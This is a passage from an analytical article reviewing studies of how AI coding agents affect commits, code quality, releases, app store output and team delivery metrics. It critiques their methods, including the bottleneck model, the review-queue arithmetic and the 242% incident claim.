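| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects where the agent was the first AI tool, commits roughly doubled in the month of adoption and lines added tripled. The gain then shrank, but six months after adoption these projects were still adding at least 49% more lines. In projects that had already used an AI editor, commits were 16% to 28% higher for about three months and then fell below the predicted level. By the sixth month they were 35% below it.

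Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the second group had already gained most of what AI could offer. But the typical project with an earlier editor also had 740 pull requests, compared with 122 for the typical agent-first project, so the editor group may have been slower to accept an agent's changes. The editor group had only 73 comparison projects. Since the data end in November 2025, the six-month figures can include only the earlier adopters.

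The researchers also included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which excludes many projects that tried an agent briefly and gave up. The Cursor study kept such projects, so its average gain would fade faster even if the tools were equally good.

The increase in complexity is hard to attribute entirely to agents, because in projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reanalysed 509 of the 518 projects and linked having AI instructions committed to the repository with a smaller decline in quality. The 273 projects with such instructions were more popular and active beforehand, so good engineering habits could explain both the instructions and the smaller decline.

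### Work in unfamiliar languages

An agent may also lead developers to attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, looked for this effect in the programming languages that 5,346 GitHub users worked in between January 2024 and April 2026. They dated adoption by a developer's first commit with Claude as co-author. They compared 2,813 people who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with 2,533 who adopted it later, using the later adopters as a comparison only for the months before they started.

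| Per developer per month | Average before adoption | Change in adoption month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used | 0.9 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Languages new to the developer | 0.3 | +1.2 | +0.1 | no clear change |
| Commits | 10.7 | +35.1 | +21.0 | +12.1 |

A language counts as new if the developer hadn't used it in public since January 2024. Using a new language doesn't mean she has learned it, since a Python programmer can publish a Rust program by describing what she wants to an agent and checking the result.

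Some of the first-month jump reflects only that the developers were active, as they are by definition in the month of their first Claude commit. The average of 0.9 languages counts inactive months as zero, and in months when these developers used any language, they used 2.9. Activity can't easily explain the whole increase, because developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months still used 2.1 more languages. Excluding every commit that names Claude leaves an increase of 1.7, although some of the remaining commits may contain unlabelled AI code.

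A bigger problem is that the decision to branch out may come before the agent. A developer may decide to build something in Rust and install Claude Code because she doesn't know the language. She would have started using Rust anyway, though perhaps with less success. Activity was already rising in the month before adoption, which fits this account, and Quispe and Xu describe their results as associations. The study is good evidence that people adopt agents when they branch out, but weaker evidence that agents cause them to do so.

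### Why the gain lasted longer at Microsoft

At Microsoft, the gain was 29% in February 2026 and still 20% in March and April. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe it as "sustained, not transient". Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot for years before they received command-line agents, so the result also counts against the idea that agents add little once people have AI in their editors.

Newer tools probably helped the gain last at Microsoft, where engineers used agents about a year newer than those in the Cursor study. If an agent fails less often, fewer people should give up on it. But the gain in the Cursor study faded in much the same way in projects that adopted before and after Cursor released its agent. Agarwal and colleagues also found a lasting gain in one group of projects and a temporary one in another during the same period, and newer tools don't explain that difference.

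Another difference is that Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers, while the Cursor study followed projects. If a developer uses Cursor on one project for a month and then moves to another, the first project's output returns to normal even though she hasn't slowed down. Such moves may be common, since the developers in Quispe and Xu's study contributed to 1.5 more repositories in the month they adopted Claude Code. But their gain in commits across all public repositories also shrank by about two thirds within two months. The gain therefore fades even when a study follows people instead of projects, although these developers were still making more than twice as many commits as before they adopted Claude Code.

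The difference between paid staff and volunteers seems more important. An employee works roughly the same hours in April as in January and usually has more tasks waiting, while a volunteer can finish a feature and take three months off. If she installs an agent at the start of a busy spell, the analysis attributes the whole spell to the agent, which overstates the initial gain, and then shows the gain fading when the spell ends. He et al. partly tested this explanation by keeping only months with at least ten commits, and the pattern became weaker but didn't disappear. Projects going dormant can't be the whole explanation, but even a very active project can have an unusually busy month.

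Employers can also keep people using a tool that volunteers would drop. The company that set out to double its merged pull requests still saw the gain nine months after adoption, though its developers had a target to meet.

Microsoft's data cover only 115 days after the rollout, which is too short to reveal the slower effects of complicated code. If complexity at Microsoft rose by 42% and slowed work as much as in the Cursor study's model, output would fall by 22%, turning a 24% gain into a loss of about 3% (1.24 × 0.78 = 0.97). There is no evidence that Microsoft's code became that complicated, and a model of lines of code in small public projects may not apply to pull requests at a large company. But technical debt far too small to cancel the first-month increase in the Cursor study could still cancel a gain the size of Microsoft's.

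## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Extra commits and pull requests don't help customers until they are released. In a May 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues tracked the extra work from lines of code through to releases. They estimate that adopting every kind of AI coding tool raises a developer's commits by about 180% but releases by only about 30%. The National Bureau of Economic Research's working-paper version gives the same figures.

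### Why the comparison group comes from the year before

The study pairs each adopter with a developer from one year earlier whose commits over the previous 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's. Going back a year keeps people who use AI in private out of the comparison group. It also avoids another bias, because by late 2025, developers who still hadn't tried an agent may have been losing interest in coding, and their falling output would have made the adopters look better. Each pair covers the same weeks of the year, so holidays affect both developers equally.

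The disadvantage is that anything else that changed between the two years counts towards the tool's effect. Many developers in 2024 probably used chat assistants too, so the results for agents measure what agents added to the tools of the year before.

The researchers divide each developer's weekly output by her average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The main figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed. Before adoption, adopters and the developers matched to them followed similar trends on all six measures, from lines of code to releases.

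To check for busy spells, the researchers used two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. They could identify Docker adopters as they did Claude Code adopters, from a configuration file in the repository. Activity surged when people adopted either product, but the surge mostly faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro subscribers, which could be chance, and 23% higher for Docker adopters, compared with 109% for users of synchronous agents. Even if busy spells explained the whole Docker effect and inflated the agents' figure by the same amount, agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

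This gain in commits lasted at least 30 weeks, while the gain in the Cursor study faded within two or three months and the one in Quispe and Xu's study shrank by about two thirds. One reason may be that the studies count people who leave differently. Demirer and colleagues drop a developer from the averages after her last recorded commit, while Quispe and Xu count inactive months as zero. Someone who installs Claude Code, builds one program and never returns to GitHub therefore lowers Quispe and Xu's average but not Demirer and colleagues'.

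Better models probably helped as well. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain fell and levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Early autocomplete users, whose model didn't improve during the study period, had no late rise.

### From lines to releases

| Change in weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Docker (no AI) |
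|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not separated | +12% |

The column for asynchronous agents shows the work that agents submitted themselves, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. The agents' pull requests rise more than their commits, which makes sense for a tool designed to open pull requests.

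The cumulative figures for commits are sums of these effects. Autocomplete contributes roughly 40%, synchronous agents bring the total to about 140%, and asynchronous agents bring it to 180%. But the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the researchers didn't follow the same people through all three generations. The 30% for releases is the sum of 10% and 20%. Asynchronous agents add nothing to it because they can't publish releases themselves, and the researchers couldn't tell which releases depended on their code. Any releases that did are already part of the 20%, since nearly three quarters of the cases behind that figure involve users of asynchronous agents.

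The 20% is also an average of very different results. Claude Code users opened 146% more pull requests and had 29% more releases. Codex users opened 62% more pull requests under their own names, but their releases didn't change. These differences may have more to do with who chose each tool than with the tools.

The 741% increase in lines comes largely from people who had written very little. For each measure, Demirer and colleagues sorted developers into ten equal groups by their earlier output:

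| Change with synchronous agents | Least active tenth | Sixth tenth | Ninth tenth | Most active tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +13,109% | +131% | +14% | −3% |
| Commits | +1,285% | +66% | +25% | +12% |
| Pull requests | +262% | +63% | +26% | +9% |
| Releases | +59% | +19% | +10% | −1% |

Someone who changed ten lines a week can easily change a thousand with an agent. In the ninth decile, lines rose by 14% and releases by 10%, so the steep decline from lines to releases nearly disappears. The researchers write that the decline holds across activity levels. This is true from commits to releases, but not from lines to commits among the busiest developers. The comparison is rough, because someone can be in the top decile for lines and the middle for releases. Still, a company whose developers program all day should expect results closer to the right-hand columns than to the headline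 figures.

### The bottleneck argument

O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a team whose commits and pull requests are increasing while features that were in progress six weeks ago remain unfinished. According to the article, product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance and release procedures had always limited how fast the team could release features, and faster first drafts only add to the work waiting for those steps. At the online shop, an agent might write five features in the time that one used to take, but if the shop's only designer can settle the details of two a week, customers still get only two new features a week.

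Demirer and colleagues turn this idea into a model. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage below with effort at the stage itself, such as grouping edits into a sensible commit or reviewing a pull request. A reviewer who receives twice as many pull requests but has no more time can't approve twice as many with the same care. The formula for how much the next stage grows is:

growth factor = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

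- **A** is the growth factor of the stage below, so A = 2 means that its output doubles.
- **θ** (theta) measures how strongly a stage depends on the one below. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase from below raises the stage's output by about 0.5%.
- **σ** (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more output from below can replace effort at this stage. Near zero, extra code is almost useless without extra review. Above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review.
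- **ρ** (rho) is σ converted into the exponent that the formula needs.

The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Assume for simplicity that θ is 0.5 and that one stage doubles its output. The next two stages then grow as follows:

[0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.21

[0.5 × 1.21^−3 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.09

Output rises 100% at the first stage, 21% at the second and about 9% at the third. If the first stage produced unlimited output, A^−3 would shrink to zero and the second stage's output would grow by a factor of 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, or 26%. Only more effort at the second stage could raise its output further.

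The θ of 0.5 is only an illustration. The researchers estimate that θ is about 0.75, which means more of the gain reaches later stages. At that value, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43% and of the one after by 25%. Unlimited output at one stage raises the output of the next by 59%.

The researchers chose the values of θ and σ that best fitted the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any increase at later stages should come only from the extra lines. For a 228% increase in lines, the formula predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The actual increases were close to these, except for pull requests, which rose by only 11%.

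The fitted formula also implies a limit for tools that only write lines of code. Because the gains shrink over five stages, even unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, and autocomplete has already delivered nearly all of that. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, which fits the model only if they also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The gap is larger for pull requests, where the formula gives 20% and the actual increase was 65%.

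### What changes if effort moves to later stages

The formula holds effort at the later stages fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, since a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more on reviewing, testing and planning. Their model can include this if E stands for the growth of effort at the later stage:

growth factor = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

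With θ at 0.5, doubling the code raised the next stage's output by 21%. If the team also puts 25% more effort into that stage (E = 1.25), the increase is 46%. If effort doubles along with the code, output doubles too. A fairly small shift of working time can recover a good part of the lost gain, but only if the people with spare time can do the later work. For example, a junior developer whose agent saves her two hours a day may not be able to use that time to approve changes to the payment system.

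In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Mert Demirer recommends smaller teams, which spend less time coordinating, and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company could retrain some of its developers for this work or hire new people. It could also keep its developers in their current roles and form more teams, each with its own project.

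AI can also take over some of the later work. In the model, a tool's effect on releases depends heavily on which stage it helps with. With the fitted values, a tool that raised pull requests by 20% would increase releases by about 9%, as much as a tool that wrote unlimited lines of code. Asynchronous agents already open pull requests, and at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests, software had taken over much of the review. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents move into later stages.

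Some of the remaining work has little to do with programming, so a tool that only wrote code faster would not shorten it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent also had to set up security certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in compliance questionnaires and answer Apple's reviewers over several days.

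### Other explanations for the gap

Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from the shrinking percentages. Their study doesn't report how long changes waited for review or how busy the reviewers were, so any other cause of the shrinking percentages weakens their case.

Wordier code is an obvious possible explanation for the increase in lines. Demirer and colleagues accept that it may inflate lines and files but argue that it can't explain the autocomplete results, because developers approve each suggestion. This argument is not very convincing, since developers can approve wordy suggestions too. The results for products without AI are a better reason to distrust the increase. Lines rose by 183% among adopters of Docker and by 179% among subscribers to GitHub Pro, although the second figure is very imprecise. Part of the large increase among AI adopters therefore seems to come from how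 the study finds and measures adopters.

Comparing pull requests with releases is safer than starting from lines of code, because wordier code can't explain a gap between them. With synchronous agents, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. Smaller pull requests could explain that gap. Demirer and colleagues argue that splitting work into smaller pieces would hide the decline in gains from stage to stage, because it would inflate the counts at higher stages. That is true between lines and pull requests, but splitting a feature adds pull requests without adding releases, so it makes the gap between those two look larger than it is. The researchers also point out that the average commit didn't get smaller, but wordier code could have hidden the splitting by making each commit longer.

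The two percentages also come from different groups of developers. The researchers had to leave developers with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption out of the release figures, because they had no baseline. Only about 12% of the agent adoptions in the commit analysis are also in the release analysis. Developers who already publish releases may well have larger, older projects, where agents tend to help less. If so, their commits probably also rose by less than the average, and part of the gap comes from comparing two different groups. The restriction also excludes people who published their first program because an agent made it possible, which may be one of agents' most important effects.

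Releases are an awkward measure in other ways. For each week, the researchers count how many of the projects a developer has worked on in the past twelve weeks had a release, whoever published it. This can miss real gains:

- A team that releases every Friday will still release every Friday when each version contains twice as many improvements.
- A project that goes from one release a week to three still counts once.
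- Many websites go live without anyone publishing a release on GitHub.

Counting releases this way can also produce gains that aren't real. If an agent helps a developer fix a typo in a popular project, that project's releases count as hers for the next twelve weeks, even though they would have happened without her. Developers with agents worked on 26% more projects, so this could account for a good part of the 20% gain.

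The Docker results are the hardest for the researchers to explain. They write that products without AI have much smaller effects at every stage, but this is true only in comparison with agents. Docker's figures fall from +183% for lines to +12% for releases, much like the autocomplete figures used to estimate σ. The model doesn't explain this decline if the Docker figures only reflect busy spells, because a developer in a busy spell puts more time into every stage. The pattern may therefore result as much from how the six measures behave as from any shortage of human effort. The release gain for agents is eight percentage points larger than Docker's, but that difference could be due to chance.

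Two replies are possible. Docker is a useful tool and may have real effects of its own. Some of the Docker adopters were also probably using AI, since they started in 2025, when an agent could have written the configuration file for them. Neither reply establishes the precise value of σ, and Demirer and colleagues describe their calculation as suggestive.

Finally, a lot of code was never meant for release. A developer who has an agent build a program to sort her own photos gets the full benefit without publishing anything. In such cases, a low number of releases reflects developers' aims rather than a bottleneck, and the unreleased programs may be worth very little or a great deal.

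Private and company software raises a similar problem, because the study covers only public repositories. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers' method finds 24% of the people who used its asynchronous agent. Those users did 73% of their agent work in public repositories, so the study describes them well, but it doesn't cover people who work only on private code. For companies, the best evidence is still Chen and Stratton's study, which also suggests that code review is the bottleneck for agents. Because their data are separate from the GitHub records, the bottleneck argument is much more credible than it would be from the GitHub results alone.

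Some gap between pull requests and releases is therefore likely, and scarce human effort probably explains part of it. The evidence doesn't support a precise figure for how much of the extra code goes unreleased, least of all the ratio of 741% more lines to 20% more releases.

### More apps, but not more use

Even a released program may find no users. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four places where people download software, using records up to May 2026:

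| Marketplace | New programs per month |
|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, about 100,000 in April 2026 |
| Google Play, for Android phones | Over 120,000 in mid-2020, 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 |
| Chrome Web Store, for browser extensions | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 |
| SourceForge, for desktop programs | No acceleration |

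The timing of the growth roughly fits the spread of agents, though not everywhere. Growth in Chrome extensions picked up in 2024, before agents were common. Demirer and colleagues suggest that older AI tools were enough for such simple programs. Google Play removes far more apps than the other stores, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

The number of new apps released in Apple's App Store kept rising in the first half of 2026. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that new apps per year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) puts the total for the first half of the year at about 560,000, which leaves roughly 324,000 for the second quarter, or 108,000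 a month.

This boom in new apps is weaker evidence about professional developers than it seems. Tilley thinks the likely cause is vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and let AI write it. Many of these people may never have programmed before. The GitHub analysis excludes tools made mainly for them, including Replit and Lovable, and covers only developers who were active before they adopted AI, so the developers it studies may differ greatly from the people making the new apps. People may also have built some of the apps because customers want products with AI in them, whether or not AI made them easier to build.

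Total use of new apps and browser extensions did not rise, even though more of them were released. Demirer and colleagues grouped them by the month they first appeared and added up each group's ratings or downloads over the next three months. They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled. The totals for iPhone and Android apps were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

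The researchers conclude from this that the extra programs brought users no major benefit, either as big hits or as many small successes. They also rule out the possibility that people found apps that suited them better, because then more of the new apps should have reached at least a small audience.

The number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share of all new apps falls. If 40,000 new iPhone apps appear in a month and 21% get at least ten ratings, that is 8,400 apps. If the total rises to 80,000 and the share falls to 14%, the number is 11,200, a third more. Ten ratings is also a high bar for a niche product, since most people never rate an app. An app for the members of one sailing club could be what its 200 users wanted and still get fewer than ten ratings. People could also switch to apps they prefer without total use rising, so the data don't rule out better matches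 between users and apps.

Demirer and colleagues leave open why use stayed flat. The new apps may be worse. AI makes it easy to produce something that a store will accept, but developers still have to test it, polish it and learn what people want, and a person who built an app in a weekend may not bother. Or good new apps may have trouble getting noticed, because people have limited time and twice as many apps compete for the same space in search rankings and recommendations. Three months may also be too short for word of mouth to spread or for a developer to improve an app in response to complaints.

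Later data should help to separate these explanations, because if people are merely slow to discover new apps, those released in 2025 should have gained users in 2026. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports Sensor Tower figures showing that downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled. This counts against a large delayed increase in use. However, the download figure seems to cover the whole store, where older apps account for much of the traffic, so downloads could have shifted from old apps to new ones without much change in the total. Researchers could settle the question by following the 2025 apps for another year or two and checking whether people who install them keep using them.

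## Whether teams deliver faster and more reliably

The main questions for a team that maintains one product for years are whether its changes reach users sooner and whether they work. Three organisations regularly publish large studies of this. DORA surveys people who work in software, while CircleCI and Faros AI, which sell tools to engineering teams, analyse records from their customers' projects. All three associate AI with more activity and more failures, but they disagree about whether teams release more.

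### DORA's survey

In 2025, DORA found that people who used AI more reported higher delivery throughput but also higher instability. A year earlier, it had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. DORA suggests that throughput improved because the tools got better and people learned where to use them, but the survey data don't show why instability didn't improve too.

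These associations are small. None of DORA's 2025 estimates is larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. AI adoption is linked more strongly to instability than to throughput. Fast teams may find it easier to adopt AI, so the survey can't show that AI made anyone faster. DORA designed a new measure of adoption for the 2025 survey, and the new questions could account for part of the reversal.

DORA measured adoption by asking people how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. Respondents estimated lead time, deployment frequency and failures by choosing a range. One range for the change fail rate runs from 8% to 16%, so a team whose rate rose from 9% to 15% would give the same answer before and after.

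People who trust AI may also be optimistic about their team, which would inflate the survey's link between AI and higher throughput. But optimists should report fewer failures, so optimism can't explain the link between AI and greater instability. The instability finding is therefore somewhat more believable than the throughput finding.

The survey is weak evidence about agents because 61% of respondents had never used agent mode when DORA ran it in June and July 2025. DORA defined agent mode as AI working in the background without direct oversight, which is close to an asynchronous agent. The survey had a separate category for using AI to make broad, coordinated code changes, so some of the 61% had probably used an agent under supervision. Still, chat and autocomplete were the most common ways of using AI.

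DORA tested whether instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher, as might happen if AI also helped teams repair faults quickly. It found no sign of this, and instability still went with poorer products and more burnout.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), the newest report on DORA's list as of June, is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI. It builds on DORA's 2025 research but doesn't update the results above. DORA tells companies to expect a J-curve, in which teams get slower before they get faster. Developers first have to learn the tools and check the generated code, and the company has to adapt its testing and approval procedures to handle more changes. DORA considers the depth and length of the dip unpredictable. That makes the idea hard to refute, since a manager can always say that a slow team is still in the dip.

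DORA also provides a sample calculator with an assumed increase in the change fail rate from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which adds $344,000 in downtime costs (InfoQ, 2026). Companies are supposed to replace this assumption with their own figures, so the increase is not a finding.

### More test runs, but few of them on the main branch

CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed 28.7 million runs from September 2025 for *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). Average daily runs were 59% higher than a year earlier, but the median rose only 4%, and the bottom quarter didn't grow at all. A few very large customers raise the average. One of them ran about 136,000 builds and tests a day, roughly ten times as many as the previous year's leader.

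| Change in daily runs over a year | Median | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All branches | +4% | +47% | +97% |
| Feature branches | +15% | +49% | +85% |
| Main branch | −7% | +1% | +26% |

A run on a feature branch tests code that a developer hasn't merged yet, so these runs include abandoned attempts and retries. A run on the main branch normally follows a merge, which makes it a better sign of finished work. But a team can merge more code in fewer runs. If it merges 7% fewer changes and each is 20% larger, it adds about 12% more code (0.93 × 1.20 = 1.12). A main-branch run also isn't a release. CircleCI's conclusion that fewer changes are reaching customers therefore goes further than its data.

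The last column doesn't clearly show that a small group of teams has used AI to deliver faster, although CircleCI writes that fewer than one team in 20 can absorb the extra code without slowing down. The column's three figures can't describe the same teams, because a total can't grow by 97% when its two parts grow by 85% and 26%. CircleCI evidently ranked each kind of activity separately. The blog post *More code, less delivery* also points out that the average run in the top group lasts six seconds, which is very short for building and testing a normal product. Some of these runs may be small automatic checks that have little to do with delivering software.

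Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years and well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. At this rate, a team that merges five changes a day would have about three failures every two days, compared with one at the recommended rate. A failed test often stops a fault before users see it, so these failures take up developers' time but aren't the same as the instability that DORA measures. The median time to repair a broken build rose 13% to 72 minutes, although on the main branch it fell slightly to 59 minutes.

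The failures have since become less common. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) puts the main-branch success rate for March at 76.7%. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports a further recovery by August. But the median main-branch workflow (a set of automated steps that a project runs together) still ran only about 1.7 times a day, while the top 5% ran 10.4 times as often.

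Total output can grow even when the median is flat, for example if agents help people start new projects. Confident Commit also reports that the number of main-branch workflows active on a typical day had grown 17% since the first quarter, compared with 40% for feature branches. Some of that growth may come from new customers. These comparisons don't separate AI users from everyone else, so AI's role is CircleCI's inference. The company also sells a product meant to relieve the bottleneck it describes.

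### Faros AI and the 242% claim

Faros AI sells software that combines a company's engineering records, including its developers' use of AI tools. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that in Faros' 2025 study, developers who used AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but delivery at company level stayed flat. Many web pages credit these figures to DORA, perhaps because Faros published them alongside a summary of DORA's report. The figures come from Faros' customer records and by themselves neither confirm nor contradict DORA's survey findings.

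For Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), the company used two years of records from 22,000 developers. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Deployments per week (a tenth of the data) | −11% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
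| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

The 242% rise in incidents per pull request has been widely repeated, sometimes with the wrong source. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) attributes it to DORA's 2026 report and lists it beside the calculator's assumed rise from 5% to 6%. But both the 242% figure and the accompanying rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents match the figures from Faros.

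The 243% is also hard to reconcile with the other rows of the table. If a team has 58% more incidents and merges 16% more pull requests, its incidents per pull request rise by about 36% (1.58 ÷ 1.16 = 1.36). With the same rise in incidents, the ratio could rise by 243% only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half. Faros probably calculated the two figures from different teams, or averaged percentage changes in a way that gave great weight to teams that started with very few incidents. A team that goes from one incident per thousand pull requests to ten has a 900% increase. The bug figures are much more consistent, since the same calculation gives a rise of 33% per pull request, close to the reported 29%. A moderate increase in faults per change is therefore more believable than a 243% rise in incidents per pull request.

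Even the moderate increase may not be due to AI. Faros has no comparison group, and AI use is usually highest in the latest quarters. If a company grew or started recording incidents more carefully over the same period, the change would look like an effect of AI. Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so measures without one are missing. The drop from 98% more pull requests in the first study to 16% in the second doesn't show a trend, because the two studies cover different sets of companies.

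### How a review queue cancels the time saved

Suppose the developers at the online shop take two working days to write each change and submit 15 changes a week, and reviewers have time for 20. If the changes arrive evenly, none has to wait. Agents then cut the writing time to half a day, and the developers submit 25 changes a week. The reviewers still clear only 20, so the backlog grows by five a week.

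| | Changes waiting | Wait for a new change | Writing and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0 | None | 2 days |
| After 1 week | 5 | 1.25 days | 1.75 days |
| After 2 weeks | 10 | 2.5 days | 3 days |
| After 4 weeks | 20 | 5 days | 5.5 days |
| After 8 weeks | 40 | 10 days | 10.5 days |

The wait in days is the number of changes in the queue divided by four, the number that reviewers clear each day. After little more than a week, the wait cancels out all the time that agents saved on writing. But reviewers now approve 20 changes a week instead of 15, so deployment frequency may rise even as each customer request takes longer.

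Real changes arrive in bursts, so queues form before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time a change spends waiting and in review is:

time in weeks = 1 ÷ (changes reviewers can handle per week − changes that arrive per week)

If reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and 15 arrive, a change takes an average of a fifth of a week, or one working day, to get through review. If 19 arrive, the average is a full week. A 27% increase in submitted changes therefore makes review take five times as long, even though the reviewers can still keep up.

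When a review backlog keeps growing, eventually reviewers read less closely, developers merge without review, or software takes over some of the reviewing, as at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests. Faros found that the median time in review was more than five times as long in quarters of high AI use, and that 31% more pull requests merged without any review. These figures have the same weaknesses as Faros's others, but Chen and Stratton also identified review as the bottleneck in their study of 718 firms. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report on research by the software company JetBrains, also describes teams under pressure from reviews.

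Outages can also delay changes after they are approved. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) links five outages in one month to rapid growth in the use of Copilot and of Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and deployments. A team that relies on Actions can't release an approved change while the service is down.

Another possible cause of delay is that developers start more work than they finish. Confident Commit illustrates this with Little's law, which holds for any stable process:

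average time per change = changes in progress ÷ changes finished per week

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes only 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. Faros found 26% more tasks that were marked as in progress but had no activity for a week. Starting fewer tasks would shorten the average time but wouldn't by itself raise the number finished each week, which depends on the team's bottleneck.

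### Which practices seem to help

DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-run organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones. It recommends small changes, strong automated testing and a good internal platform, meaning the shared tools a company's developers use to build, test and release software. These practices make sense given the review queue, because small changes take less time to read, automated tests find some faults before a colleague has to, and a good platform shortens the steps after approval.

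The direct evidence that coding agents help teams deliver faster and more reliably is modest. DORA sorted respondents' teams into seven profiles, and the two best, with about 40% of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability. A team therefore doesn't have to accept more failures to be fast. But the profiles don't show how the best teams achieved this or whether a weaker team could do the same.

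DORA also cites a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams that could test and release their work independently gained 20% to 30% in commits, pull requests and feature delivery speed. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. The comparison within one company is useful, but the teams also did different work and were not randomly assigned to their systems.

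DORA drew other results from the same survey as its main findings. According to *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), DORA found that AI did more for organisational performance where the internal platform was good, and that AI adoption harmed the performance of teams that paid little attention to users. Since 90% of organisations have a platform, the platform comparison depends on how highly people rate theirs. Someone who is happy at work may rate both the platform and the company's performance highly.

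CircleCI's evidence for efficient testing is partly circular. In its spring report, the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs had only 1.3 feature-branch runs for each main-branch run, while the median was 3.9. CircleCI recommends copying their habits, such as merging small changes early. But it chose these organisations for their many main-branch runs, which are the denominator of the ratio, so we would expect a low ratio even if their habits made no difference.

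Faros disputes that good practices offer protection, because it found that quality also declined in organisations that had strong engineering before AI. But good practices can still limit the damage without preventing it. If a strong team's failure rate rises from 2% to 3% and a weak team's from 20% to 30%, both rates rise by half, but the strong team has one extra failure per hundred deployments and the weak team has ten.

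Some companies are changing their practices without waiting for better evidence. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring of live systems and ability to undo faulty releases. A large company could test such measures by introducing them first in randomly chosen teams. For example, it could limit the size of pull requests in half its teams for three months, then compare their lead times and failed deployments with those of the other half.
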